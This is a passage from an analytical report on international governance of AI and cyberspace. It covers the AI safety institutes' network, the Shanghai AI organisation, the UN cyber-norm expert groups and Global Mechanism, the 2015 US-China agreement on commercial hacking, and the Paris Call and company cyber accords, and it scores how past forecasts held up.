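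Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests on AI models. No other international forum discussed here can offer technical work by people who have examined the systems. However, the network has no authority over companies, and governments have changed what the institutes are for. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own.

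In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel between them for AI incidents. The same month, the United States objected to global governance of AI in a Security Council discussion, in line with its vote against the Panel in February. These positions can be reconciled because a channel between two governments creates no authority above either of them.

Two further proposals are too recent to judge. In November Guterres called for an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so meeting that deadline will fall to his successor. The British prime minister's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a compact on AI, including human oversight and independent checks. The G20's advantage over both Shanghai and the institutes' network is that it includes both the United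 States and China.

### How the warnings of 2020 fared

The forecast that fragmentation would persist still held in late 2026. There was a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, an OECD partnership, a UN panel and dialogue, a network of institutes and a bilateral channel, and nobody was in charge of all of them. Some memberships overlap, with Brazil and Senegal belonging to both the OECD partnership and the Shanghai organisation. The forecast deserves only modest credit because it predicted that things would stay as they were and had no deadline.

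Cihon and colleagues' warning about slowness partly held. The UN Panel, open to every country's interests, took more than seven years from Macron's speech. The Shanghai agreement went from proposal to signature in less than a year, but Cihon and colleagues had also expected small groups of like-minded states to move faster, and published accounts suggest the agreement asks little of its members. Nobody has tried to negotiate a single body with strong powers, so the main claim, that such a body would take too long, remains untested.

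The argument about regulatory capture pointed both ways, so it is too vague to judge. It mostly described capture by companies, whereas the more obvious worry about the Shanghai organisation is capture by the host government. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely plural or will lead members to adopt Chinese standards. The organisation's leadership was still unsettled in August.

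Their most useful observation was that a central body would probably have to limit its membership "to have teeth", or accept weaker powers to get wide participation. They added that a fragmented system might let major powers join narrow agreements when they would refuse a comprehensive one. Both predictions held. None of the forums has both strong powers and wide membership, and the United States refused the comprehensive version in the same month that it accepted a channel with China. The researchers didn't foresee that an organisation could have weak powers and still lack most of the important members, as the one in Shanghai does.

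They were also right that states would shop between forums or create new ones. They noted that the United States had led most of the successful cases, but this time China created the new venue. They also feared that the public failure of a flagship institution could "strangle" better proposals that came later. That hasn't happened, since the UN Panel formed even though the Global Partnership was a disappointment.

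### Is Shanghai the 2018 proposal?

| What Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted | What the Shanghai organisation has |
|---|---|
| A place for governments to debate AI policy | Yes, for its members |
| Standards and guidelines without legal force | Technical standards are part of its mandate |
| Help for national policymakers | Policy exchanges and training |
| Officials, companies and academics working together | States are the members; other states and intergovernmental bodies may observe |
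| Compatible laws across the main AI countries | Out of reach without the United States and the EU |
| Later, if support grew: binding rules, dispute settlement and enforcement | No known provision |

The organisation has three of the six functions in the 2018 proposal, at least on paper, but they are the easy ones. It lacks the function that gave the proposal its purpose, keeping the main countries' laws compatible. It also does things the proposal never called for, such as matching buyers with suppliers. These belong more with the proposals for spreading access to AI.

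Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted an informal start, with a formal organisation to follow once governments had found common ground. China instead began with a treaty, a headquarters and a secretariat, and left finding common ground for later. The Basel Committee's experience suggests why starting informally made sense. The committee has influence without legal force because the countries with the largest banks are members, and a treaty signed by other countries can't substitute for their participation.

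The early functions that the 2018 paper proposed now exist, but they are spread across several bodies. The Global Dialogue is the widest forum for debate, and the OECD's AI principles already serve as guidelines. The revised proposal of 2020 allowed an existing body to take the lead. The OECD would be a better candidate for that role than Shanghai, though the obvious objection is that China is not a member.

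### What an inspector could count

People who want a strong regulator often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Erdélyi and Goldsmith drew their precedents mainly from banking and trade, with a brief mention of chemical weapons. That was probably wise, because nuclear inspection depends on physical facts that are only partly true of AI.

A state declares how much fissile material it has, and nuclear inspectors weigh it, seal it and look for a gap between the records and the stock. Theft creates such a gap because it removes material from the stock. Inspectors know what size of gap matters because the International Atomic Energy Agency has defined the quantity from which someone might be able to make a bomb as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

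The closest match in AI is the hardware. Advanced chips are physical objects, and training the largest models takes many of them, in buildings that are hard to hide. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that the supply of computing power was highly concentrated and that regulating it would affect nearly every use of AI. An agency could plausibly keep a register of chips and visit the sites. Its inspectors would learn much less than nuclear inspectors do, because the same machines can train harmless or dangerous models, and the difference isn't visible from the outside.

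The comparison with nuclear material gets weaker after training. A finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Some developers publish the file on purpose. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes how Chinese laboratories release models that anyone can download, modify and run. No inspector could account for all the copies. There is also no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and any threshold based on computing power would become outdated.

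Counting chips has another limit, since even a perfect count of OpenAI's chips would have given no warning of the Hugging Face break-in. Catching that kind of failure means testing the models and watching how companies run them, which is closer to what the safety institutes do. Erdélyi and Goldsmith anticipated part of this in 2018 when they wrote that violations would be hard to detect and that weaker countries would lack the expertise. An agency based on the nuclear model could register large computing sites, but it could not tell where the dangerous models are.

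### The four questions

**Did it form?** This criterion is partly met, but only if the Shanghai organisation counts as a candidate. That organisation has a signed agreement and a host city, but in early November it was still being prepared for operation. The coordinator and research organisation that Kemp and colleagues proposed have not formed, and neither has the laboratory that Marcus proposed. The UN Panel closely resembles the intergovernmental panel that Kemp and colleagues also proposed, but it excludes military AI.

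The proposal's modest first stage has been partly met, since debate and voluntary standards are within the Shanghai body's remit. The powers of a real regulator have not been granted, and nobody is negotiating them.

The Shanghai body is rated "not met" on whether the necessary members joined. It includes China but not the United States, the EU or Japan, and a body meant to reconcile the main countries' laws needs more than one of those countries. The Global Partnership, which had the other three but not China, was rated "partly met".

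Governments have not changed their conduct so far and have gone on writing their own AI laws, including the EU's AI Act. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had hoped to see an international regulator set up before this happened.

Their forecasts did better than their proposal. They correctly expected that states would refuse to hand over authority where national security was involved, and that there would be no early consensus on a strong regulator. They also thought states would probably want to cooperate sincerely, because no country could escape the changes AI would bring. The American votes and the two rival groups of members are evidence against this last forecast, though the incident channel suggests it was not entirely wrong.

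## UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace

Governments began negotiating about hacking at the UN long before they turned to AI. Russia introduced a resolution on the subject in 1998 and a year later proposed a treaty to ban electronic and information weapons, including propaganda. The United States saw the treaty as an attempt to limit American capabilities and thought that nobody could verify it. The two countries instead agreed to have a small group of experts study the problem, as the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye recounts in The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017). The experts' reports became the main source of cyber norms, voluntary rules for how states behave in cyberspace.

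### How the expert groups worked

For each round, the General Assembly requested a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the Secretary-General appointed one with experts from 15 to 25 states. Nye notes that the experts were officially advisers to the Secretary-General and did not have full powers to negotiate for their governments. Companies and civil society groups were not members.

Every member had to accept the text, so a round produced either a consensus report or no report. *Turning down the heat on cyber norms*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, points out that when a round failed, outsiders could not learn how much the experts had agreed on.

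An agreed report had no legal force, but it gained political weight when the General Assembly endorsed it. Twenty experts wrote the 2015 report. In December of that year the Assembly unanimously welcomed it and called on all members to be guided by it, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

| Round | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No agreed report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | A short report: states could develop further norms over time |
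| 2012–13 | 15 | International law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms, and more detail on the law |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No agreed report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on the eleven norms, but no new ones |

### What the reports added

The 2010 report contained little, but it came after cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, and it showed that agreement was possible. The 2013 report went further. The experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, "is applicable" to what states do with computers, and that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. Henriksen (2019), in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*, notes that the United States had held since 2011 that international law applied, while China had kept stressing how difficult it was to apply existing law to the new technology.

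The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) went further on the law. It listed principles that states must observe, including sovereignty, the peaceful settlement of disputes and non-intervention in other states' affairs. It also mentioned humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, the core principles of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. The report did not name that law because China and Russia objected.

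The eleven norms are separate from the legal findings. The experts wrote that norms do not prohibit anything that international law allows. The norms record what countries expect of each other, and so give them a standard for judging behaviour.

Under the best-known norm, a state should not, contrary to its obligations under international law, carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or impairs its service to the public. The norm does not cover accidental damage, or spying on a power company without damaging it. It covers a criminal gang's attack only if a government knowingly supported the attack. The reference to international law leaves room for attacks that the laws of war permit, although states disagree about how those laws apply.

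Another norm protects the teams that countries keep to deal with computer emergencies. It works a little like the protection of medics in war. A state should not harm another country's team or use its own to attack anyone.

The norm on supply chains is much vaguer. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy for users. In *A multi-stakeholder foundation for peace in cyberspace* (2022), writers affiliated with Microsoft ask whether this forbids states from corrupting another country's software or only means they should defend their own suppliers better. Governments could accept the norm and still disagree on this question.

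### The collapse of 2017

The next group, with 25 members, tried to settle how international law applied, but its talks broke down on 23 June 2017. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China rejected three additions to the 2015 list: the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, the right to self-defence, and international humanitarian law. The Cuban delegate argued that the additions would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and let powerful states punish others unilaterally.

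Henriksen finds the Cuban position hard to accept legally, because the 2015 report said the Charter applied in its entirety, and the Charter includes self-defence. He attributes the failure to strategic interests. The United States had the strongest cyber forces and wanted to apply existing law without new limits. Russia wanted an arms control agreement that would narrow the American lead. He suspects that China saw an advantage in keeping the law unclear for longer.

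The Cipher Brief blamed the drafting for the failure of the talks. Smaller countries had asked for more precision, but earlier agreements had been possible because the texts were vague. Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, reported that people who followed the talks disagreed about why they failed. Some said the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text before Cuba refused at the last minute. Others thought American, Russian and Chinese views of cyberspace made failure inevitable.

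Later events partly support each side. The next group of experts agreed in 2021 that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so careful wording could produce agreement on one of the three disputed points. But states still have no consensus on whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack and so justify self-defence.

### Two groups in place of one

In December 2018 the General Assembly created two groups with almost the same mandate. Russia promoted an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join, and the United States backed a new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In *Russia, US Offer Competing Vision of Cyber Norms to the UN*, Grigsby described the rival resolutions as a clash between autocracies and democracies.

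Both groups reached consensus in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May. The absence of Cuba, a difficult member, from the new GGE does not fully explain this, because Cuba could take part in the OEWG, which also agreed on a report. Both groups gave up substance to reach agreement, and neither adopted a new norm. The OEWG repeated the existing norms and advised states on how to carry them out.

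A second OEWG ran from 2021 and adopted its final report in July 2025. It replaced both kinds of temporary group with a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed this in resolution 80/16. The forum decides by consensus and works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two smaller groups support it, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their skills.

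The diplomats left most of the hard questions to the new forum. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* lists what they could not settle in 2025, including a checklist for putting the norms into practice and a fund for poorer countries. They did not mention humanitarian law, a step back from the GGE report of 2021. According to WiredGov's *UN Norms*, the eleven norms of 2015 remain the high point. The most practical result is probably a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident, though the states that use it have given it very mixed reviews.

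### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The forum first met on 30 and 31 March 2026, to organise itself. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes the two main disputes:

- **The agenda.** The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, proposed one built around the existing framework of norms and law. Iran and Russia said that its wording did not match what states had agreed in 2025. The European Union and Canada refused to change it, and the United States reserved its position.
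- **The leaders of the two smaller groups.** López wanted to appoint them herself after consulting widely, and most of the states that spoke supported her. Russia, backed by China, Iran, Cuba and others, insisted that all members approve the names by consensus.

The second dispute matters because the leaders shape what each group discusses. A consensus rule would let any state block a candidate. The meeting ended without agreement on either dispute. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, warned that if consensus came to mean unanimity, it could slow or dilute the forum's work.

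At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, states adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries but still disagreed about how to appoint the leaders. They also disagreed about which outside organisations could attend, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. States had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that had applied. A single state could block an organisation without giving a reason. Many of the organisations run or defend the networks under discussion.

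Russia also returned to the idea of a binding treaty, which it had first raised in 1999. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, says that the delegation particularly emphasized legally binding agreements. Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law has gaps and that cyberspace is too unusual for existing law to fit. Most states answer that a new treaty would cause confusion and set back what they have already agreed. The 2025 report left the possibility of a treaty open, which allowed both sides to sign it. EU Cyber Direct doubts that a permanent forum will force a choice, because the OEWG produced much of its output under the pressure of a closing date. The two smaller groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

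### The forecasts after the collapse

In 2017 many specialists thought that these negotiations were finished. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that the process "seems to have reached a dead end". Alex Grigsby, who worked there, published a journal article called "The End of Cyber Norms". The European Council on Foreign Relations published *The UN GGE is dead*, a commentary by D'Incau and Soesanto (2017). Titles leave out the conditions attached to a forecast, so the table uses the wording of the texts.

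| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D'Incau and Soesanto, August 2017: the process "appears dead in the water" | A new GGE started in 2019 and reported in 2021 | Failed |
| D'Incau and Soesanto: new laws on national security "will most likely fail in achieving consensus" | States have agreed on none | Held so far |
| Nye, August 2017: the failure "should not be viewed as the end of the process" | The talks resumed and became permanent | Held |
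| Grigsby, December 2017: a "good chance" that the United States, Russia and a few others "will agree to start new GGE talks sometime next fall" | The Assembly approved a new GGE in December 2018, but Russia promoted a rival group | Partly held |
| Grigsby: an open-ended group would "make the discussion unmanageable" | Open-ended groups reached consensus in 2021 and 2025 | Failed |
| Henriksen, 2019: the collapse had probably "put a halt to serious global efforts to find common ground" | Two global groups began work in 2019 | Failed |
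| Henriksen: no uniform legal regime "anytime soon" | None exists | Held so far |

Grigsby's forecast of new talks was the best of these because he named an event and a rough date and explained why it would happen. He expected the United States to find the other ideas in circulation so unattractive that it would return to the UN "if only to prevent these unpalatable ideas from materializing", which is close to what happened. He was too pessimistic about the open-ended group. He also thought Washington was unlikely to accept a permanent committee like the UN's committee on outer space, which had produced several treaties. In 2025 the United States accepted a permanent forum, though one with no mandate to write a treaty.

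Henriksen's timing was unlucky, as his journal accepted the article on 13 November 2018 and the General Assembly created both groups the following month. But he also predicted a turn towards regional agreements among like-minded states, and his pessimism was justified on the most contested legal questions. Schmitt (2018), in *International cyber norms*, was similarly pessimistic about a general cyber treaty and has been right so far.

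The forecasters who expected the process to end overlooked that the General Assembly could create a new group by majority vote, even if a single expert had blocked the last group's report. They also had a precedent, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs pointed out, because the first GGE had failed in 2005 and a second was at work four years later.

D'Incau and Soesanto's advice held up better than their forecast. They wanted governments to discuss everyday cyber incidents openly in the General Assembly, and the OEWG at least opened the discussion to every member state.

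### Nye's regime complex

Nye (2014), in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, had already described cyber governance as several loosely connected sets of norms and institutions. On this view, the collapse of one forum was less alarming. Nye placed this arrangement between a single legal instrument governing everything and scattered practices with no links between them.

Nye's map included the engineers who agree on internet standards, the non-profit company that manages domain names, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which 42 states had ratified, and national emergency teams that share warnings. The UN Charter and the laws of war provided a general framework. Some parts, such as domain names, had a fairly coherent system with a clear hierarchy, while others, such as security between states, were barely organised. He was partly responding to fears of a new Cold War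 over the internet, which had followed a 2012 telecommunications conference where 89 states outvoted 55, mostly Western ones. He thought many of those fears were overstated, because countries that opposed each other on one issue often agreed on another.

According to IT-Online, he also wrote that there was unlikely to be "a single overarching regime for cyberspace any time soon", and he expected cooperation among like-minded states to be the main way of avoiding instability.

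The first part of Nye's forecast has held for twelve years. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) still found a disjointed set of norm processes. By then France had launched the Paris Call, and Microsoft had proposed a Digital Geneva Convention. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime that overlaps with the Budapest Convention. The forecast deserves only modest credit, for the same reasons as Cihon and colleagues' prediction that fragmentation in AI would persist. Nye's underlying description was more useful because it explains why the 2017 collapse left so much else intact.

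The expectation about like-minded states proved less accurate. The only norms with worldwide endorsement came from a group that included the United States, Russia and China, and the agreement that most plausibly changed behaviour was between two rivals.

### The US and Chinese agreement of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone who did. The promises did not cover espionage for political or military purposes. China made similar agreements with Britain and other countries, and the G20 endorsed the idea.

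The agreement is easier to test than the UN norms because it covers one kind of conduct by one main suspect. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the US security company FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 the groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FireEye found a 90% decline in two years, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

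The timing weakens that conclusion. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Its analysts attributed the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets, and in 2015 the Obama administration was considering sanctions. The intrusions also continued, with thirteen of the groups breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

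Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported about ten compromises a month after the agreement. That can't be the low point for new break-ins, because 262 break-ins over nearly three and a half years average only about six a month. FireEye's chart showed "active" compromises, which presumably means that an intruder who stayed for six months was counted six times. The monthly figure would therefore fall if hackers attacked less or if victims found and removed them faster.

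FireEye could only see intrusions through its customers and its own sensors, and the hackers might have become better at hiding. Its head of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, said in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their motive was commercial. Whether an intrusion broke the agreement depended on both.

The improvement did not last, according to American officials. In October 2017, The Strategy Bridge's *Deviation From The Norm* discussed whether a new series of attacks would test the agreement. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies and their clients, which it said they had carried out in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated China's commitments, and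 China denied it. A criminal charge is an accusation by one party to the agreement, but it gives details of people, methods and victims that a monthly total lacks.

The agreement seems to have reinforced a decline that was already under way and to have lost its effect within about three years.

### Attacks on infrastructure

The UN norm on infrastructure was tested almost immediately. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly welcomed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A second attack caused a blackout in Kyiv a year later. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks and the NotPetya attack of 2017. Russia, which had an official among the 20 experts who agreed to the norm, denies responsibility.

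Other cases are harder to judge. In 2021 a criminal group shut down one of the largest fuel pipelines in the United States, and states have not resolved whether Russia had a duty to stop such groups working from its territory. The SolarWinds operation, discovered in late 2020, corrupted a widely used software update to spy rather than to damage infrastructure, but it arguably breached the norm on supply chains.

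In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States was placing code inside Russia's power grid. In February 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies and prepared to disrupt them in a crisis. If both accounts are right, neither country has violated the wording of the norm, which concerns damage, but both have made future violations easier.

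The Internet Governance Project (2018), a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the states that promote cyber norms repeatedly violate them. Laura Brent of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what’s the alternative?* that governments have built cyber weapons into their strategies and abandoned norms.

Incident totals add less to this argument than they seem to. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, keeps a list of significant cyber incidents, and its yearly numbers rose steeply in the decade to 2021. The rise could reflect more attacks, better detection or more willingness to publish. The list also includes much espionage, which the norms mostly permit. And no list can include the attacks that governments decided against because of a norm.

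One well-documented cyberattack on a power grid by a state that had accepted the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure shows that the norm did not stop that state. The lack of a documented attack by another state would not show that the norm had worked there, since that government may never have wanted to attack.

### The four questions

The eleven norms, Russia's treaty and the agreement between Obama and Xi asked for different things, so each needs its own score.

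| Question | The eleven norms | Russia's binding treaty | The US and Chinese agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Met, in 2015 | Not met | Met, in 2015 |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Met, though the experts asked for none | Not met | Met, though it had no independent inspection |
| Did the necessary members join? | Met: every UN member accepted them | Not met: the United States and its allies refuse | Met |
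| Did conduct change? | Not met for infrastructure | Not met | Partly met, for about three years |

The norms have a better record on the first three questions than any of the AI bodies, mainly because states could accept them without giving up any legal right or facing inspection.

One serious objection to the verdict on conduct is that the experts of 2015 wanted norms partly as a standard for judging states, and a standard can be useful even while states break it. The attacks on Ukraine's grid are easier to criticize because Russia had agreed that such attacks were wrong. But for the norms to serve this purpose, governments would have to name the one that an attack had broken, and the Microsoft-affiliated writers were still recommending in 2022 that they do so.

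The agreement between Obama and Xi probably did more than the UN's list for a while, because it came with a threat of penalties. The United States had already charged Chinese officers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions. No state faced a comparable penalty for ignoring the UN's list.

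## The Paris Call and the company accords on cyber security

Companies own most of the networks that state hackers attack, yet they had no seat in the UN expert groups. In February 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco. He wanted a treaty to protect civilians from hacking by states in peacetime, as the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them in wartime.

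### Microsoft's plan

The plan in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) had three parts:

- States would accept binding rules. They would not attack private companies or critical infrastructure, or hack to steal intellectual property. They would report software flaws to the maker instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.
- An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish the evidence that a particular state was responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he granted that the analogy was imperfect.
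- Technology companies would become a "Digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and helping nobody to attack.

Much of the first part was already in the eleven UN norms or the agreement between Obama and Xi. Smith wanted to make voluntary promises law and have someone outside government check that they were kept.

Governments had the most to give up under the rule on software flaws, because intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to break into foreign networks. Three months after the speech, WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret until someone stole and leaked its hacking tool. The attack supported Smith's argument but also showed how much the agencies valued such flaws.

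*Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a law journal commentary from the time, objected that a treaty would not be enough, and noted that Microsoft agreed. It described the Digital Switzerland as perhaps the part of Microsoft's plan most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can agree on them. Critics of Russia's proposed treaty usually objected that it would unsettle existing agreements, and the same objection applied to Microsoft's.

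The attribution body had a separate problem with access to evidence. A victim's network can show how an attack worked, but identifying the government behind it often takes secret intelligence. Lété's 2021 policy brief, *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, observed that governments are rarely prepared to share information about their cyber activities.

Smith soon lowered his expectations. In April 2017 he wrote that a convention "will take time" (Smith, 2017). In November he also proposed a "cyber Red Cross", which needed no treaty. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017), he wanted companies to pledge to help anyone injured anywhere, as medics do. By December Microsoft was presenting voluntary norms as a valid step towards a convention.

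### The nine principles

Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. Inquirer News' *France seeks global talks on cyberspace security* (2018) reported that France hoped to restart the talks on a code of conduct that had stalled the year before. States, local authorities, companies, universities and civil groups could all sign. ICT4Peace, a group that contributed to the drafting, published the full text. Its nine principles commit supporters to work together to:

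1. prevent attacks that do serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure, and recover from them;
2. protect the "public core" of the internet, meaning shared systems such as the directory of domain names;
3. strengthen their capacity to stop foreign actors from interfering in elections by hacking;
4. prevent hacking that steals trade secrets for commercial advantage;
5. develop ways to stop the spread of malicious tools;
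6. make digital products more secure throughout their life and supply chain;
7. support better everyday security habits;
8. take steps to stop companies and other private actors from "hacking back", or breaking into the computers of people who attacked them;
9. promote wide acceptance of international norms.

Signing the Paris Call brought almost no duties. Supporters agreed to cooperate in existing forums and to meet twice in 2019, with no reports, inspections or penalties. Commitments to "develop ways" or "support efforts" are also hard to break, since a government can nearly always point to some effort. The principle on hacking back was unclear even to people who supported it. John Frank of Microsoft told PortSwigger (2019) that engineers would need much more detail, because security testers break into their clients' systems with permission.

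The Paris Call's introduction was more contentious than its principles. In it, supporters affirmed that international humanitarian law and the whole UN Charter apply in cyberspace. Disagreement over this question had helped break up the UN talks in 2017. Supporters also called the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Russia has refused to join, a key tool.

### Who signed

| Date | States | Companies | Other supporters |
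|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 51 | Over 130 | About 90 civil groups and academic bodies |
| November 2019 | 74 | Over 600 | Over 350 |
| February 2021 | 79 | 688 | 374 civil groups, 33 public authorities |
| November 2023 | 80 | Over 700 | Over 380 civil groups |

The launch figures come from CircleID's *US, Russia, China Stay Out of Paris International Cybersecurity Pact* (2018) and the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace*. Microsoft published the first-anniversary figures. The other figures come from Lété and the Paris Peace Forum (2023), a French-backed organisation that runs the Call's secretariat.

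The Trump administration did not join the Paris Call in 2018. A year later Microsoft argued that the United States should find the Call easy to support, because Washington had already endorsed all of its norms except the one on elections. The United States joined under President Biden on 10 November 2021, at the same time as the European Union. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) described American support as a voluntary commitment.

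Russia, China and India had not signed the Paris Call by February 2021. The number of signatory states has since risen by only one, and the United States accounts for that increase, so the three appear never to have joined. However, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei signed in 2019, and more than 60 Indian companies and civil society groups had signed by November of that year.

### The launch remarks, scored

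The day after the launch, Information Security Buzz quoted Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate at the website Comparitech, as saying that Russia and China "will obviously not sign" because several of the principles were plainly directed at them. Neither country has signed in the eight years since, and few people in 2018 would have expected them to.

Bischoff also called the pact "mostly symbolic" because its signatories had left specific rules, goals and penalties to be worked out later. His description held, since the later work produced no binding rules. In a 2021 report by a Paris Call working group, *Advancing International Cyber Norms*, participants still described cyber norms as "fuzzy".

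Colin Bastable, who ran a security firm, said the Paris Call was a "nothingburger" that would not improve anyone's personal security. His remark is too vague to judge because he named nothing measurable. The law journal's earlier view of the Digital Switzerland has held up better. Technology companies launched a version of it in April 2018, fourteen months after Smith's speech, while negotiations on the treaty have not begun.

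### Is the Call still active?

Six working groups met during 2021. From 2022 supporters concentrated on cyber mercenaries, companies that sell hacking tools and services. In November 2023 the Paris Peace Forum gave the supporters' recommendations to the UN's Open-Ended Working Group. The supporters wanted governments to set rules for their own use of spyware, verify that vendors obey the law and consider blacklisting those that violate human rights.

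The next project produced *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), which drew on five workshops and a survey of the Call's supporters to advise governments on AI-driven hacking. The survey received 50 replies from a community of more than 1,200, which suggests that most supporters did not stay involved after signing.

The Forum has since focused on a new network that deals with the misuse of AI in cyberspace, which it launched in July 2026 and described as "building on the spirit" of the Call (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). That month the Forum and the French foreign ministry held a discussion of AI and hacking alongside the first full session of the UN's Global Mechanism. The Call therefore continues mainly as a secretariat and a source of projects, and its membership stopped growing around 2021.

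Macron reused the name in November 2026 for a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a familiar criticism from the French safety group CeSIA, that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

### What became of the rest of the plan

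The Cybersecurity Tech Accord is the companies' version of the Digital Switzerland. It had 34 members at its launch, including Microsoft and Facebook but not Google, Apple or Amazon, and more than 155 by 2025 (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2025). Members promise strong defence, "no offense", better security for users and cooperation with others. The "no offense" promise is a pledge in the strict sense, and nobody audits the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are keeping it.

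Siemens and several other large companies started the Charter of Trust the same year. It dealt with the security of products and suppliers, which Smith had barely mentioned. According to the Paris Call website, its 16 members agreed on twelve minimum requirements for supply chains. They also asked governments for binding rules on product security.

The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft and others, comes closest to the proposed cyber Red Cross. It helps victims of cyberattacks, such as charities, and studies how attacks harm people. It also took part in the Paris Call's work on cyber mercenaries.

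Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools. The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) describes the process as building on the Paris Call. The first product of the process was a voluntary code of practice for states, adopted in April 2025. By July 2026, 27 countries had signed it.

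| Part of Microsoft's plan | Who took it up |
|---|---|
| Binding rules on infrastructure and trade secrets | Nobody; the Paris Call has voluntary versions |
| Reporting software flaws instead of using them | The Paris Call encourages disclosure; the Pall Mall code lets governments buy hacking tools and sets conditions |
| An independent body to name attackers | Nobody |
| Neutral companies | The Tech Accord |
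| Help for victims | The CyberPeace Institute |

No attribution body has formed. Governments and companies name attackers themselves, sometimes jointly. In April 2026 cyber security agencies from ten countries published a warning about hackers linked to China and the networks of hijacked devices they use. Such statements can be detailed and correct, but they come from rivals of the accused state or from firms with products to sell, a weakness Smith wanted to remove. The Paris Peace Forum's *Toward a Digital Ceasefire?* (July 2026) still listed unclear attribution among the obstacles to including cyberattacks in ceasefires.

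### Ideas for the UN, or promises nobody checks

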